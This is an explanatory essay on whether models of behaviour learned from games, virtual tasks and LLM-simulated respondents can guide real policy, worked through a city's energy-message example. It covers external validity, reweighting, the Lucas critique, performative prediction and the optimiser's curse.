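# Should models learned from human behaviour in virtual environments guide real-world interventions?

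## What it means to act on a model of simulated behaviour

A behaviour model is a statistical or AI model that predicts what people will do in a described situation. Researchers have long fitted such models to surveys and sales records. Companies, political campaigns and government agencies now also draw on games, virtual worlds and simulated people, and use the results to choose messages, prices, rules and policies for real populations. Much of the attraction is cost and speed. In *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, Gligorić puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000, while a simulation can return answers the same afternoon. Whether those answers hold for real people depends a good deal on how they will be used.

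### A city picks an energy message

Suppose a city wants households to use less electricity. Its staff write ten messages, such as a comparison with neighbours' use, an estimate of the money saved, and a tip about the washing machine. They test all ten on simulated residents and post the one that works best to 200,000 homes. The message is the intervention, a deliberate change meant to alter what people do. The simulation is the source setting, from which the city learns its behaviour model, and the real households this winter are the target setting. Researchers already work on similar problems. *EnergyBridge* (2026) simulates household members who accept or reject plans for managing their home's energy, and *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) does something similar for tenants.

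The staff begin by generating behaviour with a language model, an AI system such as GPT or Claude that is trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. They give it a description of a person (a renter of 34, two children, electric heating), show it one message and ask whether this person would cut down. A language model told to answer as a person with given characteristics is called a synthetic respondent. Porter (2026), in *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters*, stresses that its output only predicts an answer, which no person has given, and sees the greater danger in how reasonable such predictions usually sound.

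On energy, even real people give reasonable answers that mislead. Nolan, Schultz and colleagues, in *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, asked 810 Californians how much four reasons mattered when they decided to save energy. Protecting the environment came top and "other people are doing it" came last. Yet people's beliefs about how much others saved predicted their own reported saving far better than their beliefs about the environment did. In a field experiment the same team found that the message about other people changed behaviour most, although its readers rated it least motivating. A language model that faithfully reproduced what people write about their motives could steer the city away from its best message. (It might instead have absorbed the published research on this very point, and then its success with the neighbour message would be a poor guide to the other nine.)

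Next, the staff fit a behaviour model to the simulated answers, perhaps a formula that gives the expected saving for each message and type of household. This step involves many choices that are easy to miss. In *EnergyBridge*, each simulated member receives a probability of accepting the plan, and the program averages those probabilities across the household, then uses a random draw to turn the average into a yes or a no. Real families may not settle disagreements about the thermostat by averaging. A close fit shows only that the formula matches the simulation, and adding simulated residents does little to bring it closer to real behaviour. A larger sample reduces random error in a human survey, but synthetic residents run on one language model share that model's errors, however many residents there are.

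Choosing the message with the highest predicted effect adds another error. If all ten messages would really cut use by 2%, and the model's predictions are typically about one percentage point too high or too low, the highest of the ten predictions will average about 3.5%. The city would then expect a 3.5% cut but get 2%, after putting effort into choosing among messages that work equally well.

Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, told real households the average energy use in their neighbourhood. Heavy users cut down, but households already below the average used more, a "boomerang effect" that a single average prediction would conceal. Predictions based on real people's behaviour can also mislead. Allcott, in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, examined 111 trials of an American home energy programme,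 covering 8.6 million households, and found that predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101. Utilities in more environmentalist areas had tended to join first, and their customers responded more. The problem is a failure of external validity, the degree to which a result holds for people, settings, treatments, outcomes and times other than those studied.

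### Measuring what the message does

To find out whether its message works, the city has to withhold it from some homes. In a randomised experiment, the city chooses those homes at random, so the two groups should not differ systematically in anything except whether they receive the message. The gap in their later electricity use is then an estimate of the treatment effect, which is the difference an intervention makes to an outcome compared with not intervening.

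*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of messages on electricity use from a trial with real students rather than simulated ones. The trial enrolled 233 students living in university dormitories in Beijing and sent them weekly messages for five weeks. One group received a text report of its energy use, another received the report as an image, and a third received the image plus suggestions that a language model had written for each student. Compared with the text report, the personalised messages cut electricity use by 0.56 kilowatt-hours per room per day. The image alone made no clear difference.

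Expressed as a saving rate, the same effect was 18.3 percentage points higher, which is the gap between, for example, one group cutting its use by 5% and another by 23.3%. Together, the two results imply that a room normally used about 3 kilowatt-hours a day, so the saving was large in proportion but small in absolute terms. The electricity analysis is based on 169 students at one university, who sent in their own meter readings, so for a city of families the figure is encouraging but not conclusive.

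Synthetic residents have no meters, so they can supply at most a stated intention to save. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) collected this sort of outcome from people in 1,515 questionnaire responses, where participants looked at sample messages and reported how much they intended to save. Li and colleagues built their trial around metered use because people who endorse a goal often fail to act on it.

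Researchers who compare predictions with people also often report the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical value lies from the average. On Nolan and colleagues' scale of 1 to 4, "other people are doing it" had an average rating of 2.93 and a standard deviation of 0.83, so many respondents gave ratings most of a point away from the average. A simulation can match the average but fail to reproduce this spread, and so miss the households that react in the opposite direction.

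Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) to 1 (they move in perfect step). Among the Californians, people's reported energy saving had a correlation of 0.45 with the belief that others were saving, but only 0.06 with the belief that saving protects the environment. Correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are the right size. If a model predicts savings of 2%, 4% and 6% from three messages that actually save 1%, 2% and 3%, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is twice the true value.

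Percentage-point error, the gap between the predicted and actual percentages, reveals that mistake. In *EnergyBridge*, the simulated acceptance rates differed from those in 584 human responses by an average of 5.3 points, and the simulation ranked the energy-management methods in the same order as people did. An error of that size does little harm when the options are twenty points apart, but it could easily change the ranking of the city's ten messages if they all lie within three points of each other. The human responses were also answers to questions about described events, so the comparison did not test whether the simulation predicts behaviour.

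Elections offer a firmer check because forecasts can be compared with the actual votes. For *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight used synthetic voters to forecast 14 races five weeks before the vote. The simulated differences between demographic groups correlated at 0.79 with those in a large poll of real voters but were too small. On a measure that gives large misses extra weight, the forecasts missed the winning margins by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. Verasight sells surveys of humans, so it has a stake in the answer, but it published its method and numbers.

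### Where the behaviour comes from

The city could instead have drawn its evidence from virtual worlds, where game servers record what players do. It might have studied how players of a town-building game ration electricity when supply runs short. These are real people making unprompted choices, often in great numbers, but they are playing a game, for reasons that may have little to do with a heating bill.

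Researchers can instead place people in a virtual version of a real task. They might give residents headsets and watch which appliances they switch off in a virtual flat with a running energy bill. This lets researchers control the situation and choose who takes part. But participants know they are being watched, and they don't get cold when they switch off the virtual heating.

Game records and virtual tasks observe people directly, but when a language model simulates residents, no person is making the choices, however much human data went into the simulation. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviews Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, who describes a range of such data. In the weakest case, a general chatbot invents a persona. A more grounded approach matches a whole simulated population to the real distribution of some characteristics. The most grounded is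 the digital twin, a synthetic respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or interview and meant to answer as that person would. Even then, that person has never seen the city's message. Researchers learn something about a human being when a player does something unexpected in a game, but an unexpected answer from a twin is evidence only about the twin until someone asks the person it was built from.

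### Who already works this way

The commercial market is growing quickly. Simile, a Californian company that sells access to what it calls "agentic twins", announced $200 million in new funding at a $2 billion valuation on 30 July 2026, less than six months after raising $100 million. It built its first model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people and later added data from a few million more, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026). The pharmacy and insurance group CVS Health, whose venture arm has invested in Simile, used 400,000 twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile puts its accuracy at 85% to 99%, but these are the company's own figures and critics contest the premise, as Dina notes in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (2026). Gallup, which works with Simile, makes the much more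 modest claim that early comparisons with its human panel were close enough to justify further exploration. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Republican strategists were using a platform called Aaru to poll simulated voters and test advertisements on them before the 2026 US midterm elections, while Democrats took up AI more slowly.

Singapore's government has started too. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, published in September 2026, describes Echo, an app in which an official pastes a draft announcement and AI personas react to it. The developers based the personas on transcripts of real focus groups and tried the app on a $2 billion scheme to help employers raise low wages. A simulated business owner objected to costs and red tape, and a simulated "critical intellectual" asked what would change once the three years of funding ended. Better wording might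 answer the business owner, but the other question is about the policy itself. GovTech tells officials to treat such reactions as "hypotheses, not conclusions" and to take them into focus groups with real people.

### Four uses of rising consequence

Echo and the city's mailing both rely on artificial people, but in very different ways. The uses below are ordered by how much they depend on the model, from least to most.

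| Use | What the city does | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | Reads simulated reactions and redrafts its messages | Some useful objections |
| Screening options before a human test | Drops seven messages and tries three on real households | The rough order of the messages |
| Estimating the size of an effect | Budgets for the predicted saving | The amount saved, with a sound margin of error |
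| Replacing the human test | Posts the winner to every home | The order, the amount, and who reacts badly |

A simulation can be quite unrepresentative and still be useful for generating ideas, because one good objection justifies the effort and a poor one takes up only a few minutes of an official's time. Echo is an example of this use.

Screening looks almost as safe because real people still decide among the finalists, but the model can reject a good option before the human trial. In an interview for *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), Stanford researcher Luke Hewitt said he would simulate an experiment on climate attitudes before running it, and that trust in the model matters less when it only helps to select conditions or wording. Yet if the model ranks the neighbour message ninth, the trial never includes it, and the city can't tell whether it would have worked.

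Estimating the size of an effect is much harder than ranking messages. Suppose the mailing pays for itself only if households cut their use by at least 1%. A correct ranking doesn't show whether any message will achieve that, since the best of ten may still save too little. Even a model whose predictions correlate highly with the real effects can be wrong about their size by half.

Without the human test, the full mailing is the first real trial. Unless the city leaves some homes out of the mailing for comparison, it could mistake the effect of a mild winter for the effect of the message. Wihbey and D'Alonzo reviewed the research on simulated opinion in *AI Simulations of Audience Attitudes and Policy Preferences*. They judged language models useful for preliminary work such as refining surveys, but generally unreliable as substitutes for people, especially on policy.

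The stakes of the decision matter, as well as how the model is used. Novelli's rules for political parties allow simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming but not for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to enter an alliance. By the same reasoning, a city might skip the human test for the wording of a reminder but require one before changing what people pay for heat.

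## When an effect found in one setting holds in another

A city that skips the human test assumes that an effect found in the source setting will also appear among real households. Social scientists have argued about assumptions of this kind since 1957, when Donald Campbell distinguished external validity, whether an effect holds beyond the study, from internal validity, whether the study measured a true effect on the people who took part. In 1982 Lee Cronbach split external validity into units, treatments, outcomes and settings. In *External Validity*, Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) added time and mechanisms, the causal steps by which a treatment produces its effect. They also read a random sample of more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals. About 65% mentioned external validity, but very few gave it a dedicated discussion.

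### What a game or a simulation changes

People choose which games they play, so players differ from their neighbours in age, free time and taste for competition, and a city can measure only some of those differences. Findley and colleagues distinguish generalising a result to the population that a sample came from and transporting it to a different population, which is usually harder. Players who live in the city are a sample of its residents, though a biased one. Applying synthetic residents' answers to the city always means transporting them, because synthetic residents are not a sample of any population.

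The treatment changes as well. A game can show its message at the moment a player decides, whereas the city's letter comes in the mail with the bills. If half the households throw it away unopened and the other half respond exactly as the players did, the average effect is half what it was in the game. Synthetic respondents always receive the letter's text, because the researcher puts it directly into the model's input.

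The outcome measured in a game may also differ from the outcome of interest. For example, cooperation may mean giving up virtual coins instead of using less electricity. Findley and colleagues treat this difference as a separate bias, which adds to the bias from an unrepresentative sample. Random assignment removes neither bias, so a perfectly randomised experiment in a game can estimate an effect in a city less accurately than a careful comparison of the city's own households.

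A result can depend on how long behaviour is measured. *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) describes a workplace experiment in which employees who received extra pay as a gift worked harder than the others for the first few hours, but no harder over the following days. A one-hour session in a virtual environment would have recorded only the initial increase in effort.

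Context includes the associations people bring to a setting. Joseph Henrich and colleagues, whose work Levitt and List also describe, ran nearly identical money games in 15 small-scale societies and found large differences in how people played. In one game, players pay into a common pot. The Orma of Kenya recognised it as a version of the harambee, a collection that households hold to build a school or a road, and they gave generously. Game designers control the payoffs and the instructions but not these associations. In a simulation, the researcher describes the context and the language model fills in the rest from its training text.

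Finally, an intervention always comes later than the behaviour a model learned from. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, argues that findings lose their value when what they describe changes quickly, as online life does. A forecast for this winter may be based on game play from three years ago, or on a language model whose training text ends before the last price rise, and either could be out of date even if nothing else differs. These parts also interact. Findley and colleagues imagine a survey experiment on aid and social trust in Liberia whose result might hold in another year, or for another measure of trust, but fail when both change.

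Mechanisms matter because the same one can produce opposite results. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, cite two field studies of bargaining. Sports card dealers discriminated against women, but in taxi negotiations in Lima men got the worse deal because they were willing to pay more for a ride. In each market, sellers used a customer's sex to guess how much they could charge. Someone who knew this could have anticipated both results, but the card dealer result alone would have led them to expect women to do worse in Lima too. Slough and Tyson (2024), in *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation*, build their whole account of external validity around mechanisms.

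### Reweighting an effect for a new population

A list of possible differences between settings can show why a forecast might fail, but not when one is justified. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) observe in *External Validity* that "threats are safer to cite than assumptions", but they set out to state the assumptions. They call an effect transportable if the analyst can calculate it for the target population from an experiment in the source population and observational data on the target.

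Their method starts with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. The analyst then adds a square pointing at every variable that may arise differently in the two settings. A square pointing at age, for example, means that one population is older. The missing squares matter just as much. If none points at the outcome, the diagram asserts that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both places. Provided that is true, this formula gives the result for the target:

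P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every group z

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. The term do(x) means that the researcher imposes the treatment instead of observing who chose it, and the star marks the target setting. The formula multiplies the experimental result for each age group by that group's share of the target population, then adds up the products. A treatment effect is the difference between two such sums, one with the treatment and one without, so the same weights apply to it.

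Suppose the players of a town-building game share a power supply, and the game shows half of them, chosen at random, a nudge (a small change in how a choice is presented, with no change in prices or rules). The nudge raises cooperation, the share of players who save power when supply runs short, by 10 percentage points among under-30s and by 2 points among everyone else. Since 80% of players are under 30, the average effect in the game is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. Only 25% of the city's residents are under 30, so reweighting the two effects to match the city gives a forecast of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.0 points, less than half the average in the game.

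The better forecast is also less certain, because older people make up three quarters of the city but only a fifth of the players, so most of the forecast depends on a small part of the data. With 10,000 players, about half of whom cooperate, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 1.0 point for the game's average and 1.7 points for the city forecast. Generating extra synthetic 60-year-olds would help only if they responded to the nudge as real ones do.

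That assumption is hard to satisfy even with human players. A 60-year-old who spends the evening in an online game is not a typical 60-year-old. If such players respond more strongly to nudges than others their age, the figure of 2 points is too high for the city, and knowing every resident's age would not be enough to correct it.

### Choosing what to weight by

Suppose the game doesn't record age, so the analyst uses typing speed instead. Typing speed doesn't affect how anyone responds to the nudge, but fast typists tend to be young. If 90% of the fast typists in the game are under 30, the nudge will appear to raise cooperation among fast typists by 9.2 points. If only 40% of the city's fast typists are under 30, the effect among them is really 5.2 points. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same argument with language skills as the stand-in for age. They add that if the two populations have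 the same mix of ages and differ only in when people acquire the skill, no correction is needed, and reweighting by skill introduces an error. The analyst can't tell which case applies from the figures for skill alone, and has to know something about how the difference arose.

Age may also be a proxy for something else. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of governance researchers, warns that a difference between subgroups may come from an unobserved factor that correlates with the grouping. Perhaps young players respond because they have free time. If so, a 28-year-old resident with two jobs will not respond like a player of the same age.

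Variables that the nudge itself changes need a different set of weights. If the nudge's effect depends on whether people open the message, the city needs to know what share of residents would open this message if they received it, which may be far from the share who open the city's letters now. Some differences between residents and players do not bias the forecast. Residents may be less inclined to look for advice about saving power, but this alone is not a problem, because the game assigned its nudge at random, so that inclination did not affect which players received it.

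### What reweighting cannot detect

A player who cooperates gives up some virtual coins, while a resident who cooperates puts up with a chilly evening. Suppose that these real stakes halve the effect within each age group, to 5 points and 1 point. The true effect in the city is then 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.0 points. The formula still gives 4.0, because it uses only the effects in the game and the ages in the city, neither of which depends on the stakes in the city. Using narrower age bands or adding income or household size doesn't help, because the effect in the game is still twice the effect in the city for every group, and so the weighted average is also twice the true value.

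On the diagram, a square pointing directly at cooperation represents the difference in stakes. Pearl and Bareinboim's rules don't permit reweighting by age in that case, so the method is sound. But someone has to know enough to draw the square, because the data from the game look the same with or without it. The diagram also leaves out anything residents do in response to the policy once they know about it. If the analyst has to put a square on every variable, the two settings share nothing, and the city can learn the effect only from its own data.

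Researchers can partly account for stakes by varying them. If some players play for in-game coins and others for real money, the analyst can see whether the effect shrinks as the stakes rise. The forecast is then more reliable for stakes within the range that players faced, but is still an extrapolation beyond it. Telling synthetic residents in a simulation that the money is real doesn't achieve the same thing, because it changes only the wording of the question and the residents still have nothing to lose.

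### The dispute over laboratory experiments

Economists had already quarrelled over this assumption in a more favourable case, the laboratory experiment, which has real people, random assignment and at least some real money. Levitt and List asked how far the generosity that people show in such experiments tells us about markets. In their model, a person's satisfaction U with an action has a moral part M and a wealth part W:

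U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

How selfishly people act depends on the stakes, the strength of the social norm against the action, and how closely others scrutinise it. Closer scrutiny makes people feel worse about acting selfishly, and higher stakes usually make them give more weight to wealth. A student with an experimenter in the room and $10 at stake should therefore be kinder than a trader in an anonymous market.

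List tested whether sports-card dealers behave the same way in the laboratory and at a card show. In the laboratory, dealers who received higher offers supplied better cards, although nothing obliged them to. At the show, where they didn't know that some buyers were working for a researcher, the link between price and quality almost disappeared unless the dealer had a reputation to protect. This is unusually good evidence because the same group of traders appears in both settings.

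The evidence on stakes is patchier. In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide a sum with a stranger, who has no say. Raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median share given from 40% ($4) to 20% ($20) in one experiment, while another found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40. Context can matter more than money. Rates of cooperation in one game vary widely depending on whether the experimenter calls it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game, and dictators give little when they may also take money from the stranger. As for self-selection, dealers who declined to join the laboratory study behaved less generously at the show than those who agreed, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

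Levitt and List accept that people may be more generous among family and close friends, or in front of a television audience, than in an experiment with strangers, so they don't claim that laboratory experiments always overstate generosity.

These objections apply to virtual sources to different degrees. People playing at home probably think less about researchers than students in a laboratory do, so scrutiny may affect records of play less. But the stakes are often even lower, and self-selection may be stronger. Language models are trained on human writing, much of it meant for others to read, so their output may reproduce the good behaviour people show an audience, even though the models themselves are not under an experimenter's scrutiny in the way a human subject is.

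Colin Camerer replied to Levitt and List that the features they describe have less effect on behaviour than they suggest, and that experimenters can relax most of them to mirror a particular target. According to *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), an essay on the exchange, he also argued that laboratory and field results often agree quite well. Kessler and Vesterlund report that he compared estimates of two measures: how much more people mind a loss than they value an equal gain, and how strongly they prefer immediate rewards. Laboratory and field estimates differed by about as much as estimates from different laboratories or different field studies did.

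That defends the laboratory against the charge of being worse than the field. It reassures a forecaster less, because if results differ among field studies, the result in the next place may differ from all of them. Camerer also distinguished a policy view of experiments, which requires a good guess about a particular target, from a science view, in which an experiment tests a general principle and needn't forecast anything. The science view doesn't help a city choosing a message, which needs a forecast about a particular place. Al-Ubaydli and List, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, answered Camerer by arguing that strong conclusions would have to wait for more field experiments designed to bridge the laboratory and the field.

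### Direction, ranking and size

Kessler and Vesterlund argue that much of the dispute applies the wrong standard, because it is about the size of laboratory effects, while most experimenters are only trying to establish their direction. Levitt and List doubt that the size of an effect carries over to other settings, but they accept that its direction probably does. Camerer's comparisons are also about size, for a few measures that he thinks are stable enough to carry over. Kessler and Vesterlund conclude that the two sides hardly disagree about direction.

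The size of an effect carries over to another setting only if the effect doesn't depend on any other conditions that vary between the settings and grows in proportion to the strength of the treatment. Its direction carries over as long as a stronger treatment always pushes behaviour the same way and the other conditions don't reverse the effect. In the example, real stakes halved the effect of the nudge, so its direction carried over but its size did not. Direction can also fail to carry over. Schultz and colleagues found the boomerang effect among light users of electricity, so a result from heavy users would predict the wrong direction for them.

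Rankings fall between the two, and Kessler and Vesterlund's examples show how a ranking found in the laboratory can reverse in the field. Laboratory studies found that charities would raise more from an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays whether or not they win, than from other methods. Field studies found the opposite, because the theory and the experiments had assumed that everyone would take part, while real donors could stay away and many did. Laboratory experiments also found that sealed bids earned sellers more than a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody buys. A field study found the reverse. Elena Katok and Anthony Kwasnica later traced the difference to the speed of the price clock, which had dropped by up to 2% of its maximum every second in the laboratory and by about 5% a day in the field. When they slowed the clock in a laboratory, the order reversed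 there too.

Kessler and Vesterlund see these as faults in particular designs, which better experiments can find and correct, and the work on clock speed supports this view. But the correction came only after the field result had exposed the problem, so a charity that had chosen the all-pay auction because of the early experiments would have raised less money.

Rankings are easily reversed because two good options often differ from each other by less than either differs from doing nothing. Suppose the city has a second nudge, a plain reminder of the peak hours, which adds 3 points at every age. It works by jogging people's memory, so real stakes don't weaken it. The first nudge leads by 8.4 points to 3 in the game's average and by 4.0 to 3 in the reweighted forecast, but in the city it adds only 2 points and the reminder adds 3. The game correctly showed that both nudges help, but a city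 that used it to pick one for a trial on real households would have dropped the better one.

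## Why acting on a model can make it wrong

Suppose the city avoids these problems by fitting its behaviour model to its own households' meter readings, and the model forecasts next week's demand very well. The model can still lead the city to a bad choice, because it learned how households behaved before the city began acting on the model.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made this argument against the large statistical models with which governments planned taxes and spending. He accepted that the models forecast the next few quarters well, but he denied that this success showed they could compare policies. They described the economy with equations of this form:

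y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is policy, e is a random shock, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To evaluate a new policy, economists changed x and kept θ the same. Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect the government to do. If the government adopts a different rule for setting policy, people who know about it will decide differently, and θ will change.

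A tax credit for firms that buy new machines shows how large the error can be. Economists had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that firms took every tax change to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end next year has an extra reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one would affect investment about 4.5 times as much as the usual method predicted. He thought more realistic delays would reduce that figure somewhat.

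Expectations can also make an effect disappear. In past data, output rose when prices rose unusually fast. Lucas explained this by supposing that sellers who see their own prices rise can't tell at once whether demand for their goods has grown or all prices are rising, so they produce more. If a government tries to exploit this pattern by keeping inflation permanently higher, sellers come to expect the inflation, and the gain in output doesn't last.

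The city could make the same mistake with text alerts. If it has sent three a year, each during a real shortage, its records may show that an alert cuts demand by 5%. A model fitted to those records would predict the same 5% cut from each alert if the city sent fifty a year, but residents who get one every week will probably stop believing there is a shortage.

A model may remain usable when the change in policy is small. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites Leeper and Zha's argument that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change, and that the old estimates remain usable until it does. One extra letter about electricity is probably modest enough, but a new tariff is not. Lucas warned against counting on slow learning, because people change their spending at once in response to a tax they know is temporary. He thought responses become predictable only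 when the public understands the rule the government is following, so policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will behave must take them "into their confidence".

### Preferences or habits

Lucas still thought prediction was possible. People's underlying preferences may stay the same even when a new policy changes their decisions, so a model of those preferences could predict what people would do under untried rules.

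Daniel McFadden tested this idea on BART, a new railway in the San Francisco area. As he recalls in Access Magazine, his team surveyed travellers before it opened and modelled how each person chose to get to work. The team forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. In 1975 the actual share was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses once the trains were running. These errors largely cancelled out in the total, but they might not for another railway.

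Randomised experiments allow a stricter test. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) describes how Wise fitted a model of housing demand only to families who had received no rent subsidy, used it to predict the subsidy's effect, and compared the prediction with the experimental result. If such a prediction is badly wrong, the fault lies with the model, because random assignment made the families with and without the subsidy alike. Todd and Wolpin had earlier run a similar test on a Mexican programme that paid poor families to keep their children in school, and their predictions were close to the experimental results.

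However, economists' estimates of supposedly stable preferences can drift. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, fitted a model of the US economy and found that the numbers describing how firms and households set prices changed with inflation. Hurtado, in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, found drift in most of the numbers that such models treat as fixed, including the one for how much more people work when pay rises. The preferences may have changed, or the models may have represented habits as preferences.

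Models fitted to records of play have the same problem. Suppose players of the town-building game store power every evening. They may dislike risk, or they may have learned that the game's shortages start at eight o'clock. Both explanations fit the records equally well, but they predict different behaviour if shortages start to come at random times. A model fitted under one set of rules can't show which explanation is right, however many players it covers. The game's developer can test them by changing the rules for some players and checking whether the same preferences still explain their behaviour.

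Language models are harder to judge. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that the Lucas critique applies less to them than to older simulations, because they can reason about a changed situation instead of following a fixed rule. The researchers told some simulated players to care about the total payoff, others about equality and others about their own payoff, then chose a mix that matched how real people divided money in simple games. The same mix predicted people's choices in two-stage games far better than a language model without such instructions. This is encouraging, though the new games closely resembled the old ones, and the researchers had supplied the preferences themselves.

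Vafa and colleagues trained a language model on taxi rides in New York until it could accurately predict the turns between two points. The street map implied by its predictions left out real streets and included imaginary ones, and the predictions became far less accurate when the researchers introduced detours. A model that has learned how people usually respond to prices could fail similarly when a city introduces an unfamiliar tariff.

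*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) found this pattern in simulated economies. Neural networks that closely matched an economy under ordinary conditions had errors up to about 40 times as large after extreme shocks, and the most flexible networks did worst. Training them on data from many policies made their errors under a new policy 10 to 280 times smaller in the economies where that policy led to conditions outside the original data. But the extra data came from the same economic model that supplied the correct answers in the test, and no city has a perfect model of its residents.

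### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also change behaviour when somebody acts on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions become wrong because people act on them. In an example from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), an epidemic forecast prompts drastic public health measures and then looks wrong because the measures worked.

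People may also try to influence the prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes bank customers who change their financial details to suit a credit-scoring model. Similarly, if the city pays households for using less electricity than it predicted, they have a reason to use more while the city collects the data.

The usual remedy is to retrain the model on new data, but using the retrained model changes behaviour again. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two things an analyst might aim for. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use gives back the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller average error once in use. Writing D(θ) for the data that result from using model θ:

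θ(stable) = the θ with the smallest average error on D(θ(stable))

θ(optimal) = the θ with the smallest average error on D(θ)

The first line evaluates every model on the same data, while the second evaluates each model on the data that acting on it would produce.

A version of their coin-flipping example shows how the two can differ. Suppose half the city's households are keen to save power and the other half are reluctant. Left alone, 60% of the keen households and 40% of the reluctant ones save power on a given evening. The city then tells each household its predicted chance of saving. People partly live up to the prediction, so one that is 10 points above 50% raises the real chance by 2.5 points. To measure error, the city counts saving as 1 and not saving as 0, then averages the squared gap between outcome and prediction.

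| Prediction for keen households | Share that then save | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (from the original data) | 62.5% | 0.235 |
| 63.3% (stable) | 63.3% | 0.232 |
| 70% (optimal) | 65% | 0.230 |

The stable prediction is exactly right on average. The optimal one is 5 points too high, but its average error is smaller because it moves households further from a 50% chance of saving, which makes them easier to predict. For reluctant households, the optimal prediction is instead 5 points too low. It gives them a 30% chance of saving, and the share that save falls from 40% to 35%. A city that wants to cut electricity use therefore shouldn't make accuracy its goal, even accuracy that accounts for people's reactions.

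Repeated retraining would take the prediction for keen households from 60% to 62.5%, then to 63.1%, and eventually to the stable 63.3%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles this way if the measure of error has a suitable shape and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. If people react too strongly, the prediction may never settle.

Finding the optimal model is harder because data collected under one model generally don't show how another would perform in use, as the later survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out. A simulation could show this only if its residents reacted to predictions as real residents do, but records from before the city started making predictions don't contain those reactions.

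### The optimiser's curse

Using a model to choose between options creates an error even if nobody changes their behaviour in response. The apparent 3.5% saving from the ten equally good messages was an example of the optimiser's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Suppose the prediction for each message is right on average. The message the city picks has a predicted effect at least as high as that of the truly best message, and a true effect that is no higher. The city therefore overestimates its pick by at least as much as it overestimates the best message. Since its overestimate of the best message averages zero, its overestimate of the pick averages zero or more.

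If ten options are equally good and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest prediction will be too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations. For example, if ten messages have no effect on electricity use and the simulation's errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the message that looks best will appear to cut use by an average of about 3.1 points.

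Real messages differ in their effects, so suppose the true effects average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 point. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24 points, and the highest of ten predictions is, on average, 1.54 × 2.24 = 3.4 points. Real differences account for a fifth of the variance in the predictions, 1/(1 + 4), so the true effect of the message with the highest prediction is on average a fifth of what the model predicts, about 0.7 points.

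Picking the winner is still better than picking at random, which would deliver nothing on average. Even a city that knew every true effect would get only about 1.5 points. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) likewise describes the curse as expecting too much, which does not necessarily make the decision bad. The decision is bad if the mailing pays for itself only above 1 point and the city sends it because it expects 3.4.

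The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported from a simulation that contained an error. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations.

Their remedy is to shrink each prediction towards what the city would have expected before running the simulation:

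shrunk estimate = prior average + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (prediction − prior average)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e is the standard deviation of the simulation's errors. With a prior average of zero, s = 1 and e = 2, the formula reduces a predicted effect of 3.4 points to 0.7, which is the winner's average true effect.

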